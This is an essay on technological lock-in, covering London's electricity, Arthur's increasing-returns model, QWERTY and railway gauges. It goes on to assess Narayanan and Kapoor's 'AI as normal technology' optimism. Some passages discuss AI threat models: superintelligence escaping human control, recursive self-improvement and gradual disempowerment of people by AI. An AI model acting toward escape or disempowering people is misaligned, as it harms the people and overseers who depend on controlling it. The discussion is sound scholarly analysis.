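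London's electricity supply in the early twentieth century shows that laws can be as hard to change as machines. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home. The engineers were competent and their equipment was good, but since 1882 Parliament had tied electricity supply to the boundaries of local governments, some of them medieval, because councils could not regulate a company that extended beyond their borders. In 1926 Parliament created a national board to build a grid, but standardizing the frequencies took about two more decades.

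According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), Hughes considered technology "quite tamable", partly because small-town councils in Victorian England had held up electrification for years. But the councils are poor evidence that people can tame an established technology, because they were resisting a system that hardly existed yet. Hughes himself thought that as a system matures, society influences it less and it influences society more.

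The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because it implies movement, while the result is often closer to paralysis. It quotes a software engineer who complained that everything he wrote had to build on Windows or other existing products. More seriously, momentum can become a circular explanation, as Bijker said of power, if the only evidence for it is that the system lasted. Hughes avoids this when he names the organizations that had something to lose and describes what they did to protect it.

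### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge was more concerned with timing. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

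Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today those effects are obvious, but people have built suburbs, shops and jobs around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on an established one, so anyone who wants to change it has to change them too.

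Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies that would be easy to correct. With these, people would discover a mistake quickly, and both the mistake and the remedy would be cheap. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and distrusted projects that took a long time to build, cost a lot up front and needed specialized infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle.

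He also described how planners can entrench a technology by being cautious. Electricity planners who fear shortages assume demand will grow strongly and build plenty of power stations. Consumers get used to the ample supply and use more, so the forecast appears correct. Planners then have little reason to try smaller stations or better insulation.

Croy objected that making a technology easy to correct also costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on this without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He also thought that Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance, since by 1990 they could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of petrol cars. Croy recommended developing several alternatives at once, including some that would be easy to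 correct. He seems right, because a government can use Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, such as long construction times, to judge which of two designs will be harder to change, but not to decide how much extra to pay for the other one.

The history of leaded petrol fits the dilemma only partly. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when companies began adding it to petrol in 1923, and public health specialists objected within two years. The influence of experts who played down the danger was more of a problem than a lack of warning. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Removing the lead was slow, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. But it did not require moving suburbs, because refiners could change the fuel and carmakers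 could adapt the engines. Some parts of an entrenched technology are therefore much easier to change than others.

### Rebuilding the centre of Utrecht

Anique Hommels, a Dutch scholar of technology, studied attempts to change things as large as a city district. *Unbuilding Cities* (2008) starts from the puzzle that planners find it very difficult to change what is already there, even though people think of cities as never finished. One of her cases is Hoog Catharijne, a complex of shops and offices in Utrecht, which she had also analysed in *Obduracy and Urban Sociotechnical Change* (2000).

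In the early 1960s the construction company Bredero proposed to rebuild the area between Utrecht's main railway station and its old town. The resulting complex, Hoog Catharijne, opened in 1973. Its designers put pedestrians on a covered level above the traffic, so people arriving by train walked through a shopping centre to reach the town. To make room for cars, the city drained part of the Catharijnesingel, a canal once part of the medieval moat, and built a short motorway along its bed.

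Many residents came to dislike the complex, and by the late 1980s the city wanted to redesign the whole district. But it could no longer decide alone, because investors owned the shopping centre and the railway needed the station, and both wanted to stay in business during any building work. The city and its partners worked on a joint plan for years without carrying it out.

Hommels used Bijker's concept of the technological frame to explain why the district was so hard to change. The parties disagreed about it, and she thought that fixed ways of thinking limited what each of them could accept. Her book adds two other sources of obduracy. A structure may be too closely connected to its surroundings to be changed separately, or it may reflect a planning tradition that has outlasted the people who started it.

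The city eventually dropped the joint plan, and in a 2002 referendum voters chose a design that would bring back the canal. Builders removed the motorway, and in 2020 boats could again travel all the way round the old town. Bernsteiner and Ninan, who studied the restoration, consider it a success. The shopping centre is still there, and the canal now runs under it.

Aibar could fairly cite Utrecht as a black box that people reopened. But getting from the first redesign plans to a complete canal took about thirty years, roughly three times as long as getting from Bredero's proposal to the opening. The people who reopened it also had the backing of a city government, a referendum and a great deal of public money. Digging took only a small part of the thirty years, which supports Hommels's emphasis on disagreement. Agreement alone would not have been enough, though, because restoring the canal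 also meant rerouting the traffic and removing the road.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology can also be hard to displace when nobody is defending it and no single structure prevents the change. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known explanation in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where many people get cars at the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first they drive on both sides. Once slightly more of them happen to keep left, keeping left is safer, so others join them until everybody does. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small reward would not persuade any individual driver to switch.

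This is lock-in, a state in which earlier adoption of one technology leaves later adopters with too much to lose by choosing another, even one they would have preferred. Arthur (1989) presents the full model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People arrive one at a time and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of them, the R-users, value A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half, the S-users, value A at 8 and B at 10. Suppose each adopter of a technology makes it worth 0.1 more to everyone who comes later, perhaps because more people can repair it.

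If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, the next S-user values A at 8 + 0.1*a* and B at 10 + 0.1*b*. The S-user will choose A if 0.1(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, which means that A must lead by more than 20 adopters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that A's lead must exceed the user's original preference for B divided by the benefit that each adopter adds, which here is 2 divided by 0.1.

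| A's lead over B | Extra value of A to an R-user | Extra value of A to an S-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

Until one technology leads by more than 20, each R-user adds one to A's lead and each S-user takes one away. Since the two types are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead changes as if by coin toss. Chance eventually takes it past 20 in one direction, after an average of 441 arrivals if indifferent users follow their original preference. Either technology can win, but a lead of ten gives A a 74% chance of winning. After A has won, every newcomer chooses it, including the half who would have preferred B, so a historian who saw only those later choices might conclude that everyone had preferred A.

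The model also shows why the timing of a policy matters. When A leads by 21, a government can persuade an S-user to choose B with a subsidy of just over 0.1. At a lead of 100, it has to pay an S-user more than 8 and an R-user more than 12. Paying each newcomer just enough to choose B until the lead fell from 100 to 20 would cost about 484 on average, and would only reopen the competition. Arthur pointed out that a small late subsidy achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the leading technology and lock everyone into the other. He thought a government that knew which technology it wanted should act early, but recognized that it often wouldn't know.

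In this example neither technology is better for everyone, so A's victory hurts S-users and helps R-users. Arthur also constructed a case in which everyone loses. The first user gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves three times as fast. After ninety adoptions, A would be worth 19 and B 31. Each newcomer still chooses A, because nobody benefits from being one of B's first users.

These results depend on Arthur's assumptions that users can't wait to see what others do, that no company owns or promotes either technology, and that each new adopter keeps adding value. If the benefit stopped growing after a technology's first fifteen adopters, it could never exceed 1.5. That would not outweigh an S-user's original preference of 2, so A and B would share the market. A claim that a real technology is locked in therefore needs evidence that its advantage is still growing with use, or has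 already grown large enough to outweigh what people would otherwise prefer.

### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it although a better layout, which August Dvorak had patented in 1936, was available. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better.

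Liebowitz and Margolis told the story for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The most impressive evidence for Dvorak came from a US Navy study in 1944. Fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard increased their speed by 75%, while eighteen given further training on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, whereas for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had conducted the experiment himself.

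A later study for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, was small, but its design makes it much better evidence than the Navy's. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old speeds on the new keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The study concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

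Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized Arthur's theory, arguing that people can often foresee a bad outcome and make money by preventing it. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it at a loss to the first twenty users, after which B would be at least as attractive as A. The discounts would total about 63, and the company could recover them by charging later users more. On this view, an inferior technology will last only if replacing it would cost more than the switch is worth, in which case keeping it is sensible.

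In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert judges that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the cost of switching but did not refute David's account of how QWERTY had won. In David's account, typing schools and manuals first taught touch typing on QWERTY, offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that they had done so in those early years. Puffert also cites Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, who estimated that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis preferred studies that put the difference at 2 to 6% at most.

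Even if Norman is right, the keyboard is a weak example of people trapped with a bad technology. Computer users can change the layout in software, and most don't because of habit and the inconvenience of using other people's keyboards. But Arthur's model does not depend on this example, and there are others. Cowan (1988), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, which gave them a long head start over designs that experts considered better. This is hard to prove, since nobody developed the rival designs as much.

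Liebowitz and Margolis's main test is whether someone could profitably replace a technology. Puffert points out that this leaves out who wins and who loses, which is what Winner cared about most. Rebuilding a low bridge might cost more than bus passengers would gain, but their buses still can't use the road.

### What to ask about a claimed constraint

Anyone who claims that a technology constrains people should first estimate what it would cost to reverse it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows that this cost can be very high even when every piece of equipment is replaceable. More than half the world's railway routes use the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge has lasted because new wheels have to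 fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wheels. Spain chose a wider gauge, and Puffert reports that an estimated cost of $5 billion had prevented conversion. Spain has instead built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge, which avoids some of the cost by leaving the old network as it is.

It also matters who would bear that cost, because a change that benefits a country as a whole may still be a bad bargain for whoever has to make it. Puffert describes how British railways went on using small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War. One historian estimated that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other businesses owned many of the small wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay their owners a lot of compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.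 Similarly, some farmers would like to control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but a farmer can't do this alone if pesticide drifts over from the neighbours' fields and kills the insects. In both cases, someone might be willing to pay for a change and still be unable to make it happen.

How hard a technology is to undo also depends on whether the constraint comes from the artifact itself or from the contracts, markets and laws around it. As with Moses's parkways, the test is what would remain if the rules were repealed. Without any railway laws, Spain's old lines would still be too wide for French trains. The old coal wagons, by contrast, soon disappeared once the state had taken over both the mines and the railways. They had stayed in use mostly because of divided ownership and regulation, although someone still had to pay for new wagons and for tracks and sidings that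 could take them.

The two kinds of constraint often support each other. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies depend on fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together. A government that closes a coal-fired power station, for example, may also have to deal with long-term supply contracts and a workforce trained for that station. A constraint that comes from the law is not necessarily easier to remove. The parish boundaries that divided London's electricity supply were centuries older than any of its generators, and the councils that depended on those boundaries had votes.

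## The case that institutions can shape what AI does to society

London took decades to standardize its electricity because Parliament and the councils changed so slowly. Some writers on AI find such slowness reassuring because it gives people time to decide what to do with a new technology. Adaptation-based optimism is the view that AI's effects will be manageable because institutions can shape them as people put AI to use. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

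Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades. They are arguing against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, a system so much more capable than people that it could escape their control. They also explicitly reject technological determinism, including the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They think a technology's effects on society come from complicated interactions with the people who use it, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they observed that hardly anyone had foreseen "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people developed while using chatbots. Many had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which in their view had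 not happened.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into four stages. A sudden advance at the first stage need not cause a sudden change at the last, because different factors limit the speed of each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around the same ideas |
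| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Costly errors, knowledge that nobody has written down, and limits on experimenting with people |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time it takes to learn a tool and change habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The need to change organizations, professional norms and laws |

The second stage can be slow even when the method is excellent. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which produces better data, but developing them took more than twenty years because a mistake on a public road can kill someone.

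Hospitals had similar trouble with a tool for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a maker of medical software. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think errors like this explain why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. In an earlier review of about fifty uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, they found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Caution is probably part of the reason, but simple methods may also have lasted because they often predict about as well as complicated ones.

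Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, reorganized the work, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

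The electrification of factories is good evidence that the effects of a powerful technology can take decades to arrive. It is weaker evidence that people will control those effects, because factory owners gained from electric power by rearranging their factories to suit it.

### How far AI has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor supported their claim about speed with an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not think this showed that AI was spreading faster, because computers were expensive and most people who had tried AI used it infrequently.

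Those figures are now out of date. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the same series of surveys, reports that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026. Among employed people, 40.5% used it at work. It was used for 5.3% of all work hours, at least one and a half times the share in 2024. If people who use AI at work have the same hours as other workers, they used it for about five hours of a 40-hour week and saved about two.

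Use of generative AI at work has not risen steadily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of workers in the same survey used it in May, for 6.3% of work hours. Use had fallen by August, but the fall could reflect summer holidays or chance differences between samples, so it is weak evidence that people are giving AI up.

According to the tracker, AI also reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, so its number of users has grown quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most people use it lightly is better supported. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe its use at work as "widespread but shallow", because workers in many occupations use it, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Larger firms are more likely to use it. Willison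 (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts government survey data up to October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. These figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the Census Bureau began asking about a wider range of uses in November 2025.

AI's economic effects have been small so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*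 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found small effects on jobs and productivity. It cites OpenAI's recent result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

A spectacular discovery in an economy that has hardly changed fits Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. They argued in their guide that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities keep improving fast, so a breakthrough doesn't count against them. But someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in a few years would also predict small effects now. Carollo and colleagues themselves think most of the transition is still to come.

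### Points of leverage

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor boiled their thesis down to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They argued that this gives individuals, organizations and governments "many points of leverage". A system that reads medical scans, for example, affects no patients until a hospital buys it and doctors decide when to trust it. Regulators can set conditions on its use, and courts can hold someone liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system and better technical design can't remove them.

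Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that institutions can use this leverage is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, and losing its licence helped put it behind Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. They conclude that safety contributed to commercial success in an industry where regulators could revoke a company's licence. That is plausible for Cruise, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and Waymo also had funding from Google's parent company that let it move slowly.

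Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went badly. Companies competed to make their recommendation algorithms more compelling, and regulators were slow to act. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault. It is much harder to show that a stream of recommended videos harmed a particular teenager, and researchers still disagree about how much harm such feeds do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, institutions will have leverage mainly where somebody can trace a harm to a product. That may exclude many of the effects that worried Winner, such as the concentration of an industry, which involves no single event like a crash to investigate.

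Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim very weak, and think that people who share their outlook will find it almost tautological. It does have exceptions. Carollo and colleagues found that the rush to build data centres had raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to affect inflation, so people can pay for the development of AI whether or not they use it. Still, it is hard to deny that an AI system usually has to be used before it changes much. The step from having points of leverage to using them well is more doubtful, and is the one most open to a charge of social determinism. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this by calling their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

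### Resilience or restriction

If people can't predict the effects of AI, they need to cope well with surprises. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It includes steps people take in advance, such as setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and supporting a free press.

They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. A government might do so by licensing developers, restricting exports of computer chips, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on the model can stop most misuse. A model that helps someone write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud. Safer browsers, better-trained staff and filters that catch fraudulent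 messages work against fraud whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

They also think governments would struggle to enforce restrictions. Many organizations know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so inspectors would have to watch ever more people to keep the same control. Restriction would leave a few companies in charge of the most powerful systems, and most other businesses would rely on them. A flaw in one model could then affect everyone at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' employees would have enough access to study the models' dangers thoroughly.

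Winner thought the atom bomb required a rigid, centralized chain of command. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will build something similar around AI because they believe AI is as dangerous, although AI itself does not require it. They fear people who use AI for their own ends, including the people in charge of it. They admit that releasing open-weight models spreads power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They recommend releasing such models cautiously while preparing to change course.

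The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justified extraordinary government action. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganize a company first. Safety depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

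Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which automatically test software for faults, have for years found far more of them than people can. Anyone could download these programs, including criminals, but they became mainly tools of defence because the owners of software could search it more thoroughly than outsiders could. But in the early years of the internet, before defences improved, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk for a time, and allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

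The history of fuzzers is encouraging for large software companies, which can afford to look for faults and fix them, but a small hospital may have nobody to do either. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for this work, though they acknowledge that the United States government does such things poorly. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many local bodies to act on what they learn. Decades of added procedures and chances to block decisions have made all of this harder. An emergency order to a few AI companies is much simpler, so Kapoor and Narayanan think governments will be tempted to issue one. Their preferred policy depends on institutions that they don't expect to perform well without reform.

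### Doubts that the optimists share

Optimists about adapting to AI accept that it may be harmful and unfair. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected normal AI to cause harms like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including lost jobs in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had brought exploitation and harsh working conditions. They wanted governments to compensate people harmed by automation, and to consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. "Manageable" here means that societies can respond to such harms, though many people may suffer before they do.

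Higher productivity may not benefit society either. The 2025 guide notes that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI can set off an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither is better off, and the judge has twice as much to read. Each firm may still have to buy the software to avoid falling behind.

Institutions may also fail to reform even when everybody can see the problem. American air traffic controllers, for example, still depend on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. This both supports and weakens the optimists' case, because an institution that can't replace its old equipment will not rush to hand its decisions to AI, but it may be just as slow to deal with harm from somebody else's AI. Slow diffusion gives people time to adapt only if the institutions that have to respond move faster than the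 technology spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their largest concession in a footnote, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In the main text of the guide, they gave this possibility little weight because, they argued, a cleverer system would still meet the same obstacles outside the laboratory.

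### The position in late 2026

By November 2026 they were paying it much more attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization called STABL, whose tasks include measuring how close AI is to improving itself. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but still think human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects occur.

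Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. Defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously. They treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit them. One example is opposing self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

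On medicine, Kapoor and colleagues differ from both determinists and defenders of the status quo. A determinist may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a defender of the status quo may answer that new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether scientists and regulators could make them faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers.

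On this view, institutions have to change a good deal to keep serving their purpose, but some of the obstacles that slow AI down also keep people in charge of it. In an online note, Narayanan wrote that the "human bottleneck" in work that AI has mostly automated is "a good thing and is essential for remaining in control". He cited software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, which still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. Reformers can change institutions and keep people in control if they can tell useful checks from pointless delays, but often the same procedure both protects people and delays something useful. A long drug trial keeps a good medicine from patients, but it also reveals side effects that a short one would miss.

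Kapoor and colleagues do not think AI can yet do open-ended research by itself. It has progressed rapidly on problems whose answers are easy to check, but when they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Narayanan accepts that these weaknesses might soon disappear. He thinks the balance between people and AI could break if AI develops its successors with no human involvement, and that governments would do better to regulate this process than to limit the computing power companies use.

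This changes the original argument more than its authors suggest. In 2025 they advised people to worry less about how fast AI develops and concentrate on how organizations deploy it. A rule against closed-loop self-improvement would apply inside AI companies, before anyone outside uses the resulting system. If Narayanan is right that such a rule matters so much, one of society's most important opportunities to shape AI's effects comes during development.

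### Resistance to gradual disempowerment

Other scholars have drawn on the sociology of technology to argue that people will not accept whatever AI brings. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this argument in response to a set of related pessimistic scenarios. In "gradual disempowerment", a term from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI does more and more of the work in the economy, culture and government. Institutions then depend less on people and gradually stop serving them, without any sudden takeover. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a related process in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses.

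Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds these scenarios too deterministic. They include feedback that makes matters worse, as when people who lose their jobs also lose the influence they might have used to protect other jobs. But Jedlička thinks they leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that limits it.

The scenarios also neglect how people interpret what is happening to them. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that people may similarly act against AI because of what they expect from it, long before it can do what they fear. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that the approach of very advanced AI could cause even if it never arrives. This is close to the constructivists' idea that groups respond to the meaning of a machine, but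 Jedlička applies it to a machine that does not yet exist.

The most important omission is probably conflict. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than the machine-breakers did.

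These cases show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička admits that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it. Jedlička complains that they treat conflict only in passing, but does not explain why the security forces would fail.

Jedlička does not share Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of optimism. Jedlička expects a more volatile future than the scenarios describe, possibly with violence between people who depend on AI companies and people whom AI has pushed aside. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often corrected their mistakes with earlier technologies, but Jedlička warns against assuming they always will, since only those that survived can look back on their success.

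Jedlička also lists lock-in among the mechanisms that the scenarios neglect. Before the American Civil War, railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory helped to make one the standard. Early decisions about AI may last in a similar way. Companies are now choosing what data to train their models on, what rules to build into them and whether to let anyone download them. Jedlička expects these choices to leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. Different countries will make different choices, which is one reason to expect several futures rather than a single path to disempowerment.

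But lock-in could also defeat the resistance that the rest of the argument relies on. People who object to a system may have to wait until its harms are visible, and by then other people's jobs and businesses may depend on it. Jedlička recognizes this danger and gives the example of fossil fuels, whose risks became clear only after they were deeply entrenched.

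## Whether this optimism repeats the constructivists' error

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to shape AI's effects by deciding how to use it. Winner complained that constructivists, too, explained technologies by people's decisions, and overlooked how a technology limits the decisions that follow. A critic could turn this resemblance into an argument:

1. Constructivists made a technology's effects depend on social choices and ignored how an established technology limits those choices.
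2. Optimists about adapting to AI make its effects depend on choices at deployment.
3. They have no adequate account of how AI, once deployed, narrows those choices or shifts power among the people who make them.
4. So they repeat the constructivists' error.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is reconstructed here from what Winner wrote about sociologists and what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI. The optimists' critics usually have a different complaint. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the optimists underestimate how far AI may surpass people. Jedlička draws on the sociology of technology, but uses it to accuse the pessimists of determinism.

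Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the optimists' theory leaves something out. The theory could still give the right answer, just as a bridge designed without regard for wind can stand on a sheltered site. Whether AI's effects turn out to be manageable depends on how much the missing factor matters.

### What constructivists said about persistence

Constructivists would deny that they ignored the limits an established technology sets. In *Do not despair*, Bijker himself raised the objection that if an artifact can mean different things to different groups, anything seems possible at any time, and the analyst can explain change but not why so much stays the same. He thought a good theory had to explain both. His answer was closure, which he considered "almost, but not completely" irreversible. A cyclist with a flat tyre thinks of the repair kit left at home, or of a better air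 tyre, but not of going back to solid ones.

This account explains persistence by what people can imagine. But a cyclist who thought of solid tyres would still have to find some that fitted the wheels on sale.

Bijker opened the same article with a story that shows the difference. In October 1989 Bijker and Pinch drove along a double-deck freeway in Oakland, California, and hardly noticed it. The next day an earthquake brought it down. On television, some engineers said they had known it was weak but lacked the money to reinforce it. A man who lived beside the freeway told a panel of experts that people like them had always driven past looking down on people like him. Bijker used the story to show how a collapse exposes the politics and economics inside a structure that everyone takes for granted. But the man had apparently never taken the freeway for granted, and it stayed where it was even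 though he knew what living beside it meant.

Other constructivists also rejected the extreme view. In a note to the reply to Winner, Aibar listed the "explicit avoidance of social determinism" as an important feature of the school. Maastricht University, in its account of Bijker's career, calls it a mistake to conclude from constructivism that anything goes, and says that his research broadened in the 1990s to include power, democracy and vulnerability. These denials show that leading constructivists didn't believe society could do whatever it liked with a machine, but they don't explain why some groups have more power than others. Klein and Kleinman found that in the original version of SCOT those reasons "remain largely invisible".

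The accusation is wrong about the milder school. In *Introductory essay*, which opens their collection on social shaping, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) wrote that technological determinism contains "a partial truth", because technology affects how people live together. They put Winner's essay on the politics of artifacts first in both editions of the collection. They also warned that people who adopt a technology may be choosing far more, economically and politically, than they realize.

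The critic should therefore limit the opening claim to strict followers of SCOT, who explained why technologies persist mostly by shared meanings and said little about unequal power. The narrower claim is well supported, but it means "the constructivists' error" applies to only some constructivists.

### Where the optimists put the choice

The claim about deployment accurately describes what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. It fits Narayanan's current position less well, because he now favours regulating how AI companies let AI develop its successors. But even in 2025, their emphasis on deployment made them less like constructivists than the critic implies.

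Aibar distinguished constructivism from what he called the neutrality thesis, which holds that technology develops independently of society and that values matter only when people decide how to use the finished product. Constructivists rejected this because they found that social groups and their values shape technology from the earliest stages of design. Someone who tells the public to worry less about development and more about deployment is closer to the neutrality thesis than to SCOT. A constructivist would ask who decided, before any hospital or school bought a chatbot, what it should refuse to do or how agreeable it should be.

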